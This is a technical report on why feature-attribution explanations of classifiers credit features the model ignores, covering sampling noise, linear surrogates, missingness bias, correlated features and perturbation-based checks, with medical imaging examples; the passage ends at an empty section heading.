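# Removing spurious features from black-box explanations by perturbing the input

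## What is a false-positive attribution?

A post-hoc explanation describes how a trained machine-learning model produced an output, without changing the model. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input, called a feature, by how much it contributed to the output. A feature might be a pixel or patch in a photograph, or the applicant's income or age in a loan application. People use attributions to check whether a model's output depends on acceptable features, but the scores can be wrong. A false-positive attribution gives a high score to a feature that contributed little or nothing, while a false negative gives a low or zero score to a feature that contributed substantially.

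Suppose a classifier reads chest X-rays and returns a probability of pneumonia. Some of the X-rays carry a watermark, a hospital code stamped in the corner. If the hospital that stamps its images also treats sicker patients, the code predicts pneumonia even though it has nothing to do with the lungs. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, cite earlier work that found pneumonia and COVID-19 classifiers learning such shortcuts. If an attribution for one patient's X-ray highlights the corner, whether it is right depends on what the classifier does with the watermark, which is hard to establish. Muhumuza and Kalenzi found a component in one image model that concentrated on the corner instead of the lungs in 123 of 200 X-rays. When they switched off the same component in a classifier trained on chest diseases, the predicted label changed in 4.9% of those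 images and in 5.2% of the others. They think that other components carry the same information. But a classifier that didn't use the watermark would give the same result, so attention to a watermark is poor evidence that the output depends on it.

### How the scores are computed

The model's output on an input $x$ with $d$ features is $f(x)$, and the score of feature $i$ is $\phi_i$. Most of what follows concerns five methods. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes them in one notation, which makes their differences easy to see.

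Occlusion is the simplest. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image and watched the classifier's output:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with feature } i \text{ replaced})$$

If the probability of pneumonia falls from 0.80 to 0.50 when a grey square covers the watermark, the watermark scores 0.30.

LIME removes many features at once, many times over, and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cut an image into patches, grey out random sets of them, and collect the classifier's answer for each altered image $z$. They then look for the weights $w$ that minimise

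$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\Big(f(z) - w_0 - \sum_i w_i z'_i\Big)^2$$

where $z'_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is still visible and 0 if it is grey. This is ordinary linear regression, except that the factor $\pi_x(z)$ makes altered images count for more the closer they lie to the original. The weight $w_i$ is the score of patch $i$. LIME also caps the number of patches with a non-zero weight, so that a person can take in the result.

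SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a set of features other than $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known. If features are revealed one at a time, starting from none, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is the average change in expected output when $i$ is revealed, taken over every possible order. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, and Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for the exact sum at about 20 features. Lundberg and Lee therefore offer Kernel SHAP, which estimates the same values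 with a weighted linear fit like LIME's, using weights chosen so that a fit over all the sets gives the Shapley values.

The gradient asks about small changes only. Its score is the derivative

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

that is, how fast the output moves when feature $i$ moves a little and everything else stays put. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used it to draw saliency maps, pictures of the pixels to which a class score is most sensitive. It has a known blind spot. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the whole output of 1 is owed to $x$.

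Their own method, Integrated Gradients, repairs this by adding up gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ (a black image, say) to the actual input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the integral is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

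Occlusion, LIME and Kernel SHAP work as black-box explainers because they only need to submit altered inputs and read the outputs. The gradient method and Integrated Gradients need derivatives, which usually require access to the model's internals.

The methods can disagree even when all of them are applied correctly. Sarpong and Commey work through $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. If $x_1$ is a shadow on the lung and $x_2$ is the watermark, the classifier raises the alarm only when both are present. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give each feature ½. Occlusion gives each feature 1, since removing either one stops the alarm. With a baseline of $(1,0)$, the same lung without the watermark, Integrated Gradients gives the shadow 0 and the watermark 1. These scores correctly describe the effect of adding the watermark, but a reader would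 be wrong to conclude from the zero that the classifier ignores the shadow. A score therefore needs checking against something other than the formula that produced it.

### Two standards of truth

One standard is that the model responds to the feature. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, make this precise with the example of a watermark on an X-ray. They vary feature $j$ within a chosen distance of its present value while holding every other feature fixed. If the output does not change, the model is insensitive to the feature there. If it changes by at least a chosen amount $\varepsilon$, the model is sensitive to it. In their experiments, they moved each feature by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and set the threshold for sensitivity at the 80th percentile of the variation measured on a comparison sample. Looser or stricter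 choices would reclassify some features.

By this standard, a feature is ignored if its value does not affect the model's output on realistic inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients assigns zero to any variable on which the function does not depend at all, and the Shapley value has a matching guarantee. But a classifier that ignores watermarks on real X-rays may still react to them in an image that is half black, which is the kind of image explainers routinely feed to models. If it does, neither guarantee applies to the watermarks.

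The other standard is that the feature carries information about the target, which is what the model is supposed to predict. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, call this the statistical association property. An attribution method has it if a non-zero score for feature $x_j$ always indicates that $x_j$ and the target $y$ are statistically dependent. A non-zero score for a feature independent of $y$ is therefore a false positive. The property doesn't require informative features to receive non-zero scores, so it doesn't define false negatives.

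The two standards give different results in two situations. In one, the watermark may be correlated with pneumonia across the region's hospitals, while this classifier, trained on unstamped images, does not use it. Crediting the watermark is then a false positive by the first standard but not by the second. In the other, a model may respond to a feature that carries no information about the target, such as a suppressor variable, which the model uses to cancel noise in other features. Crediting that feature is correct by the first standard but a false positive by the second.

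The better standard depends on what the reader wants to learn. Someone studying the causes of pneumonia has little use for a list of what one classifier reacts to. Haufe and colleagues also argue that explaining the model's function alone is not enough even to find its faults, because the same response can be a harmful shortcut or a useful correction, and distinguishing them requires the data. That seems right about diagnosis, but one has to know what the model responds to before asking why. Altering an input and reading the output provides evidence only about the model's response, because the test doesn't use true labels. Unless stated otherwise, this report therefore uses the first standard, under which a false positive is substantial credit given to a feature the model ignores.

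### A spurious feature can deserve its credit

Researchers use the word "spurious" in different ways. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, apply it to a signal that predicts the label but has "no meaningful connection" to how the data came about. Their example is a hospital tag on a hand X-ray, where the model's task is to estimate the patient's age from the image. They say that deciding whether a signal is spurious takes domain expertise. Bilodeau and colleagues treat the problem of spurious features as whether something the model should ignore affects its output. Muhumuza and Kalenzi call an image spurious when the component they studied attends to the corner more than twice as much as to the centre. In what follows, a spurious feature is one that correlates with the label or the output without causing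 it, whether or not the model uses it.

"Spurious" therefore describes a feature, while "false positive" describes an error in an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues built models for which they knew both whether a feature was spurious and whether the model relied on it. They pasted the tag onto the hand X-rays of all the pre-pubescent patients and trained on the result. To confirm that a model relied on the tag, they added it to untagged images that the model had put in another age class and counted how often the prediction switched to "pre-puberty". They counted a model as reliant if its prediction switched more than 85% of the time. An attribution that credits the tag in one of these models is a true positive, and it is the most useful information on the attribution map.

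Deleting a spurious feature from an explanation would hide a fault in the model. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) put a watermark on 80% of dog photographs and 20% of cat photographs, then trained classifiers on them. The classifiers scored 0.92 on new images with the same imbalance, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of the classes. They scored 0.79 on images where the watermark was equally common on both animals. A pneumonia classifier that relied on a hospital code in the same way would do well at its home hospital and badly at others. If the code were removed from its explanation for being medically irrelevant, the doctor would see a sensible-looking map of lungs and heart while the classifier still used the code. The fault has to be fixed in the model or its training data.

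The same credit is a false positive if the classifier ignores the watermark. Adebayo and colleagues also had models whose predicted class switched less than 10% of the time for any of the signals they tested. They showed these models tagged X-rays and compared the attributions with an ideal map that credits only the tag, using an index of visual similarity on which unrelated images score close to zero. For the hand X-rays, four attribution methods scored between 0.46 and 0.61 on these models, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 on the models that did rely on the tag. The maps for the models that rarely switched were fainter versions of the maps for the models that relied on the tag, and a doctor with only one map would have trouble telling which kind of model it came from. Some of that credit may be correct, because a switch rate below 10% still allows for some reliance on the tag, and the rate misses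 shifts in the output too small to change the predicted class.

Clark and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty. Pixels under a watermark received about twice the average credit whether the watermark had been informative, uninformative, or absent in training. Even the models that had never seen a watermark did not fully ignore it, since their score fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the test images carried one, so the credit it received in those models is not a clear case of false attribution. Both experiments used methods that rely on the model's internals, so they don't show how often occlusion or LIME would make the same mistake.

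### Counting the errors

Attribution scores vary by degree, so counting errors requires a cut-off above which a feature is treated as credited. Suppose an X-ray is divided into ten features, the pneumonia classifier responds to four of them, and an explainer credits five.

| | Classifier responds | Classifier ignores |
|---|---|---|
| **Credited** | 3 true positives: right lung, heart outline, watermark | 2 false positives: collarbone, left/right marker |
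| **Not credited** | 1 false negative: left lung | 4 true negatives: ribs, diaphragm, shoulder blade, image border |

Sensitivity is the share of used features that receive credit, here 3 of 4, or 75%. Specificity is the share of ignored features that receive no credit, here 4 of 6, or 67%. The false discovery proportion is the share of credited features that are false positives, here 2 of 5, or 40%. The false discovery rate is the expected value of that proportion, or its average over many explanations produced in the same way.

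The watermark counts as a true positive because this classifier uses it. If the same map were given as the explanation for a classifier that ignored the watermark but was otherwise identical, the watermark would move to the right-hand column. Sensitivity would drop to 2 of 3 and specificity to 4 of 7, and the share of false discoveries would rise to 3 of 5.

Raising the cut-off removes false positives but eventually removes true positives too, so Bilodeau and colleagues report sensitivity and specificity at 40 cut-offs. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) counts the same two errors, which it calls "false attribution" and "omission", for language models that list which pieces of supplied information influenced their answer. It averages sensitivity and specificity, which would give 71% for the table above. Crediting everything, nothing or a random selection gives 50%.

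That average can make an explainer look better than it is when most features are irrelevant, as most patches of an image may well be. Suppose the sensitivity stays at 75% and the specificity at 67%, but the X-ray is divided into 100 patches, of which the classifier still uses four. The explainer finds three of the four, but it also marks a third of the other 96, or 32 patches, as relevant. So 32 of the 35 patches it marks, or 91%, are false positives.

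## How does an explanation come to credit a feature the model ignores?

Some of the 32 false positives in the last example could be due to chance, because the explainer queried the classifier too few times. Others would remain no matter how many queries it made. These arise when the explainer fits too simple a formula to the classifier's outputs, when its masks produce images unlike anything in the training data, or when it fills in missing features in a way that shifts credit between correlated ones.

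### Too few samples

Take a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, where both features follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two features, the Shapley value of the ignored one is

$$\phi_2 = \tfrac12\big[v(\{2\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac12\big[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\})\big]$$

Once $x_1$ is known, learning $x_2$ changes nothing, so the second bracket is exactly zero. The first bracket is the difference between two averages of $x_1$ over random draws from the data, and both averages should be 0. If the explainer estimates each from its own 10 draws, neither will be, and the score of $x_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.22. At an input where $x_1 = 1$, the correct score of $x_1$ is 1, so an ignored feature can easily receive a fifth as much credit as the only feature that matters. Using 1,000 draws per average reduces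 the standard deviation by a factor of ten, to 0.02, but requires a hundred times as many queries.

The problem is worse with many features, because readers look at the top of the ranking. If 96 ignored patches each had an independent error of that size, about four would fall above 0.45 or below −0.45.

This kind of error is the easiest to deal with. If the explainer reuses the same draws for both averages, the two contain the same values of $x_1$ and their difference is exactly zero. A user who can't change the explainer can run it several times and see how much the scores vary. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) measures the noise this way, using standard deviations over 20 repeated estimates at a fixed number of samples. A stable score may still be wrong, because the errors described below are much the same in every run.

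### A straight line fitted to a bent function

LIME summarises the classifier's outputs as a weighted sum of the visible patches. Suppose an X-ray has three patches, and the classifier outputs 1 when patches 1 and 2 are both visible and 0 otherwise. The explainer queries all seven masks that leave at least one patch visible, then fits a linear model by ordinary least squares, weighting each query equally. Patches 1 and 2 each get a coefficient of 0.625, and patch 3 gets 0.125 even though the classifier ignores it.

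Nothing here is random, so more sampling wouldn't help. The false credit comes from a small imbalance in the masks. Those that show patch 3 show one of the other two patches on average, while those that hide it show 1.33. At 0.625 per patch, this imbalance alone would make the line's predicted alarm rate 0.21 lower when patch 3 is visible. The actual rate is only 0.08 lower, at 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 3. The line adds a separate score for each patch, so it can't represent an alarm that needs both of the other patches, and the fit assigns the remaining 0.125 to patch 3. Adding the eighth mask restores the balance, and the scores become 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

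If the output were a weighted sum of the visible patches, the missing mask would have done no harm, because the linear fit would have matched every output exactly. This kind of false credit requires both a nonlinear function and an uneven set of masks. LIME draws its masks at random, so some unevenness is normal. Kernel SHAP's weights remove the problem when the fit covers every subset of patches, which is rarely feasible. Staying closer to the original input also helps, since most functions are closer to linear over a short distance.

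### Masks that change the answer by themselves

Suppose the pneumonia classifier ignores the collarbone on every real X-ray, but a grey square anywhere in the picture lowers its probability of pneumonia by 0.10. Occlusion covers the collarbone with a grey square and takes the drop in probability as the collarbone's score, so the collarbone scores 0.10 even though the square caused the drop. The ribs and the image border get the same score for the same reason.

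Real classifiers behave like this, often on a much larger scale. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named the effect missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches of photographs and ran a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional image classifier, on the results. It classified a photograph of a flatworm with some patches missing as "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", and it was wrong whether the masks covered the most relevant patches, the least relevant ones or a random selection. With only a quarter of the image blacked out, the predictions already had little to do with what was still visible. With half of each image blacked out, predictions across the whole test set were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton.

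An explainer built on such outputs has the same problem. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different mask colours and compared the top-scoring patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the lists agreed hardly more than random lists would, so the explanation depended mostly on the mask colour, a setting that most users never think about.

A vision transformer can avoid this problem because it cuts the image into patches and processes each as a separate unit, called a token. One can therefore leave out a patch's token instead of painting over the patch. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer's prediction usually stayed the same even when the tokens for large parts of the image were left out, and when it changed, the new class was usually related to the old one. But leaving out tokens requires access to the model's internals and only works for models with this design.

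Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) give a medical example in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. Their classifier is also a vision transformer, but they mask patches by blacking them out. It correctly labels a brain scan "tumour", but when they mask regions unrelated to the tumour, the label flips to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Those regions would get a large occlusion score, which a doctor would read as evidence that the classifier found signs of disease in healthy tissue. Across many scans, masking pushed predictions towards "healthy" even when the masks avoided the central patches where tumours usually are.

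To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the classifier predicts each class on masked inputs with how often it does so on clean ones:

$$\text{bias}(f) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{masked}} \,\|\, p_{\text{clean}}\big) = \sum_{c} p_{\text{masked}}(c)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{masked}}(c)}{p_{\text{clean}}(c)}$$

$p(c)$ is the share of inputs that the classifier puts in class $c$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they move apart. If a classifier labels half of the clean scans "tumour" but only a fifth of the masked ones, the bias is $0.2\ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8\ln(0.8/0.5)$, or about 0.19. The measure is crude because it would be zero if masking flipped as many scans from healthy to tumour as from tumour to healthy, however many answers were wrong. Some of the shift it measures is also legitimate, because "healthy" is a sensible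 answer when the mask covers the tumour.

Their correction, MCal, leaves the classifier alone and adjusts its outputs. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. MCal passes the vector of logits $z$ through an affine layer, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

$$R(z) = Wz + b$$

The fitting procedure uses pairs of clean and masked inputs to choose $W$ and $b$ so that the corrected answer on the masked input matches the original classifier's answer on the clean one as closely as possible. With four classes, $W$ and $b$ contain 20 numbers in total. The fitting problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global one, and the test runs for which Sridhar and colleagues report times took at most five seconds. Since the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, they recommend a separate layer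 for each masking rate.

They tested it on eight medical datasets, four of which appear here with the bias under each treatment:

| Dataset | No correction | Retraining on masked inputs | Built-in handling of missing parts | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.009 |
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.007 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.161 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
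| Breast cancer measurements | 0.102 | 0.006 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |

MCal beat retraining on seven of the eight datasets, all but the brain scans. Surprisingly, 20 numbers can compete with retraining a whole network, though the comparison somewhat favours MCal because it used a separate layer for each masking rate, while one retrained model handled all of them. Sridhar and colleagues report that a single MCal layer usually does worse than retraining. The transformer results also do not fit well with those of Jain and colleagues, who nearly eliminated the bias on everyday photographs by making a transformer disregard the missing patches. The same approach did little for chest X-rays and made things worse for brain scans.

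The explanations may not improve as much as the bias measure does. Sridhar and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP on the brain scans, kept only the top-ranked patches, and found that the corrected classifier retained more of its original confidence than the uncorrected one. But MCal is fitted to recover the clean answer from a partly masked image, so confidence could rise without any improvement in the ranking. It is also fitted to answer "tumour" even when the mask covers the tumour, so the explanation could give that region too little credit. Strictly speaking, the resulting scores describe the classifier plus its correction.

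MCal doesn't need the classifier's weights, but it needs a score for every class. Many commercial models return only a label or text, so MCal has no scores to adjust. Sridhar and colleagues applied it to GPT-4o-mini, a commercial language model, using the model's logits on selected medical exam questions. In one question, LIME assigned more importance to the word "hematuria" (blood in the urine) after the correction. A doctor would agree that the word matters, but that isn't evidence that the model relies on it, and Sridhar and colleagues call for further tests.

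A more cautious correction changes the classifier's confidence but never its predicted class. In *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025) observe that masking inputs makes classifiers badly calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities no longer match how often their predictions are correct. Their method, ReCalX, divides all the logits by a number that depends on which of ten masking levels the input falls into. On a ResNet-50 with blacked-out pixels, it cut the worst calibration error from 0.418 to 0.013. The usual version of this correction, fitted only on clean images, can make calibration worse. For one transformer, it raised the worst error from 0.262 to 0.306.

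ReCalX divides every logit by the same positive number, which keeps them in the same order, so it could not fix the explanation of the brain scan. If blacking out irrelevant regions drops the probability of a tumour from 0.95 to 0.10, ReCalX can raise the 0.10 towards 0.50 but not past it, and the irrelevant regions would still score at least 0.45. Someone auditing the classifier's decisions may be right to accept this limitation, because it comes from leaving those decisions intact.

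### Correlated features

An explainer for tabular data also has to put something in place of a missing value. In this example, the model is again $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, but the two features now have a correlation of 0.9. The input to explain is $(1, 1)$.

SHAP needs the expected output when it knows only some of the features, and there are two common ways to fill in the rest. Independent replacement draws the missing values from the whole dataset, without regard to the known ones. Conditional replacement draws them only from cases that match the known values. In symbols, with $S$ the known features and $\bar S$ the missing ones,

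$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent of one another. In the example they differ in a single place:

| Known features | Independent | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 0.9 |
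| both | 1 | 1 |

Someone who knows only that $x_2 = 1$ can predict that $x_1$ is probably near 0.9, and conditional replacement counts that as a contribution from $x_2$. Putting the numbers into the Shapley formula gives

$$\phi_1^{\text{cond}} = \tfrac12(1 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.9) = 0.55, \qquad \phi_2^{\text{cond}} = \tfrac12(0.9 - 0) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.45$$

The ignored feature takes nearly half the credit. With independent replacement, $x_1$ gets 1 and $x_2$ gets 0, as it should.

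This doesn't contradict the guarantee that the Shapley value gives zero to an unused feature, because that guarantee applies to $v$, the table of expected outputs, and not directly to the model $f$. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) explains the distinction using the same function with two perfectly correlated yes/no features. Under conditional replacement, $v$ depends on $x_2$ even though $f$ doesn't.

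Independent replacement gets the right answer by querying the model on pairs of values that almost never occur. To work out what $x_2 = 1$ contributes alone, it combines that value with values of $x_1$ from the whole dataset, about one in six of which are below −1. Among real cases with $x_2 = 1$, fewer than one in 100,000 has an $x_1$ that low. The answer stays right as long as the model just returns $x_1$. But suppose the model also adds 5 to its output whenever $x_2$ exceeds $x_1$ by more than 2. This almost never happens on realistic inputs, so the model still ignores $x_2$ for practical purposes. Independent replacement now gives $x_1$ a score of 0.61 and $x_2$ a score of 0.39, and the ignored feature again gets false credit for much the same reason as the healthy tissue in the brain scan.

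So the explainer must either query the model on unrealistic inputs or credit features that merely predict the ones the model uses. Researchers have argued about this choice for years. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes these two approaches as by far the most common in practice.

Janzing and colleagues defend independent replacement on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, since one can enter any value for them. Setting $x_1$ by hand leaves $x_2$ unchanged, however the two are related in the world. The right average therefore keeps the missing features at their usual distribution, as independent replacement does, and nobody needs to know why the features are correlated. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional replacement and offered the independent version as a convenient approximation. Janzing and colleagues think the approximation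 was the correct definition and that attempts to "improve" it have made SHAP worse. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. Conditional averaging treats whichever feature is known as if it caused the others, so the assumed direction of cause and effect changes from one feature to the next.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) objects that a model's output on an impossible input has no clear meaning. In reinforcement learning, a system chooses actions according to its state, and independent replacement can create a state that could never exist. The paper also plays down the method's main advantage, which is that ignored features get no credit, because flexible models use nearly every feature at least a little. If ignored features are rare, a guarantee about them has little value.

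Crediting an ignored feature can also be useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders used an applicant's neighbourhood to discriminate by race. Suppose a loan model receives both race and postcode but uses only the postcode. Independent replacement gives race a score of zero, which is correct for the model's formula but would wrongly reassure an auditor. Conditional replacement gives race some credit because race is correlated with postcode. But it requires a model of how the features depend on one another, which is hard to build well, and errors in that model affect the scores.

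*True to the Model or True to the Data?* concludes that the choice between conditional and independent replacement depends on the application. If the question is which inputs the model responds to, I think independent replacement is the better starting point, provided that someone checks how the model behaves on the odd combinations it produces. The 0.45 that conditional replacement gives the ignored feature is an error for this purpose, and it doesn't shrink with more data or better estimation. Conditional replacement would also give close to 0.45 to a feature with a tiny effect and a correlation of 0.9, which is nearly as misleading, so the problem matters even if completely ignored features are rare.

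### False alarms in trained models

Small examples can't show how common false credit is in models of realistic size. Adebayo and colleagues tried to find out in 2022, using the tagged hand X-rays described earlier as well as tagged knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. For each task, they compared models that relied on the tag with normal models trained without it. The four attribution methods were the gradient, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image) and Guided Backpropagation (a modified gradient).

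Their False Alarm Measure scores the similarity between two attribution maps for the same tagged image, one from a normal model and one from a model that relies on the tag. A high score means a user could mistake the normal model for the faulty one. They also scored maps from both kinds of model against the tag-only ideal. They considered similarities of 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and those above 0.75 high. The ranges below cover the four methods.

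| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal model and reliant model | 0.51–0.68 | 0.45–0.69 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Normal model and tag-only ideal | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Reliant model and tag-only ideal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |

On the dog photographs, the plain gradient's maps pointed to the tag slightly more clearly when the model wasn't relying on it. Normal models scored 0.76 against the tag-only ideal, and reliant models scored 0.71.

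The tag accounts for only part of the similarity in the first row. On images without a tag, maps from the two kinds of model already had similarities of 0.32 to 0.42 for three of the methods and 0.64 to 0.75 for Guided Backpropagation. Adding the tag raised the similarity by 0.10 to 0.29 for those three methods. For Guided Backpropagation on hand X-rays, the similarity fell from 0.75 to 0.68, which suggests that this method produces similar maps for the two kinds of model whatever the image contains.

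The experiment doesn't identify the cause. None of these methods fits a surrogate or masks patches, but a tagged X-ray is off-distribution for a model trained without tags, and the model may respond slightly to the tag. Integrated Gradients also multiplies each pixel's average gradient by its difference from the baseline, so with a black baseline, a bright tag gets more credit than dark tissue for the same average gradient.

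A map that credits a feature the model ignores doesn't necessarily change what people decide. In the same work, 200 participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 to 5. When shown SmoothGrad maps of a normal model, participants gave a median rating of 4, whether or not they had been warned about spurious signals. The maps may have wrongly suggested that the model relied on such signals, but there is little sign that they led people to reject a sound model.

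### Checking an explanation by deletion

A deletion test checks a suspicious map by deleting the patches it credits, and takes a changed prediction as evidence that the credit is deserved. But deleting a patch means painting over it. Brocki and Chung (2023) point out in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks* that performance may drop because information was lost or because the masked image is strange, and the test can't separate the two. It can even give an explainer a better score for finding the patches whose masking disrupts the model most.

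Jain and colleagues tested four rankings of patches on a ResNet-50: its own LIME explanation, one from an identical network trained from a different random start, one from a transformer, and a random ranking. Removing the top-ranked patches flipped predictions at roughly the same rate for all four, so by this test LIME was no better than chance. When they tested a transformer and removed patches by dropping tokens, its own LIME explanation clearly did best and the random ranking did badly.

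One remedy is to include masked images in normal training. When Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet with half the patches blacked out at random, its own explanation did better than the other three. Brocki and Chung similarly trained with random black pixels and squares. They deleted pixels in order of importance, then in the reverse order, and measured the gap between the two curves, which is zero for a random ranking. With the extra training, the gap for Integrated Gradients on photographs of food grew from 11.6 to 67.7, while the model's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 81.5%.

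As Brocki and Chung describe it, Remove and Retrain (ROAR) takes the ranking from the original model, deletes the top-ranked pixels throughout the data, trains a new model on what is left, and measures its accuracy. It repeats this with larger and larger fractions deleted. Since each new model is trained on images with such masks, the masks are no longer unfamiliar input, and a fall in accuracy is much better evidence that the deleted pixels carried information.

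But ROAR measures how well a new model can do without a feature, which can differ from how much the original model used it. Suppose the target is $x_1$, the model is still $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and the correlation is 0.9. An explanation correctly credits $x_1$. If a tester replaces $x_1$ with its average and keeps the old model, the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1. If the tester retrains, the new model switches to $x_2$, predicts $0.9x_2$, and has an error of only 0.19. With a perfect correlation the error would stay at 0, even though $x_1$ is the only feature the original model used, so a small rise in error under ROAR is poor evidence of a false positive.

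The same caution applies to good results. Decker and colleagues used a remove-and-retrain (ROAR) test to support ReCalX. On an electricity dataset, deleting the three features ranked highest after the correction raised the retrained model's loss by 33%, compared with 24% for the uncorrected ranking. The corrected ranking was better at finding information that other features couldn't replace, but this doesn't show that the original model ignored the features the correction ranked lower. ROAR also requires the training data and the means to train many models, so someone who can only query a finished model can't run it.

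## How can perturbing the input remove a false attribution, and what does it leave?

Someone who can only query a model can test a suspicious attribution by changing the feature and checking whether the output changes. If an explanation attributes a pneumonia prediction to a watermark on an X-ray, the tester can submit the X-ray with and without the watermark and compare the two predicted probabilities. If they are the same, the attribution is probably false. Another method changes the input, checks how the explanation changes, and reduces the attributions that vary. This removes some false attributions, but it leaves false ones that stay stable and reduces the attributions of some features the model does use.

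### Watching the output

To test a feature directly, the tester must first know which feature to suspect. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, recommend using pairs of images with and without an artefact when the tester knows about the artefact beforehand, but nobody can anticipate every artefact in a real dataset. The tester can instead take candidate features from an attribution, check them one at a time, and set the attribution score of any that fail to zero.

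*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) turns the test into a rule that if feature $j$ scores higher than feature $k$, changing $j$ should move the output more than changing $k$ by the same amount. An explainer's faithfulness score is the share of test inputs on which changing the top-scored feature moves the prediction more than changing the bottom-scored one. This is a weak test, since random scores would pass about half the time. A second measure detects false negatives by counting low-scored features that shift the prediction or the explanation when changed.

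*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026) describes a similar check for AI systems already in use. The check replaces each of the top features with a neutral value and records how much the prediction changes. It then computes the rank correlation between the features' credits and these changes, rescaled from 0 to 1. Suppose three features have credits of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and replacing them changes the prediction by 0.01, 0.20 and 0.10. The rank correlation is −0.5, which rescales to 0.25. The check flags this explanation because 0.25 is below the default threshold of 0.5 and the top feature's effect of 0.01 is below the default threshold of 0.05. According to the paper, such a result indicates that the top feature isn't driving the decision.

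That conclusion can be wrong. Suppose a classifier's probability of pneumonia is 0.6 if there is a shadow on one or both lungs, plus 0.3 if there is a watermark. One X-ray shows shadows on both lungs and a watermark, so the output is 0.9. Erasing only the left shadow leaves the output at 0.9, and so does erasing only the right one. Erasing only the watermark lowers it to 0.6. The classifier therefore appears to use only the watermark, although the shadows supply two-thirds of the output. The Shapley values are 0.3 for each of the three features, so a tester who relied on erasing one feature at a time would delete two correct attributions.

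Zhou and colleagues make this objection to tests that remove features in order of importance, using a function that returns 1 when either of two inputs is active. Erasing both shadows together solves the problem and lowers the output by 0.6. But an X-ray divided into 100 patches has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical. If the output changes on a realistic altered image, the model responds to the feature, but an unchanged output may mean either that the model doesn't use the feature or that something else in the image is enough to produce the same output.

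### Watching the explanation

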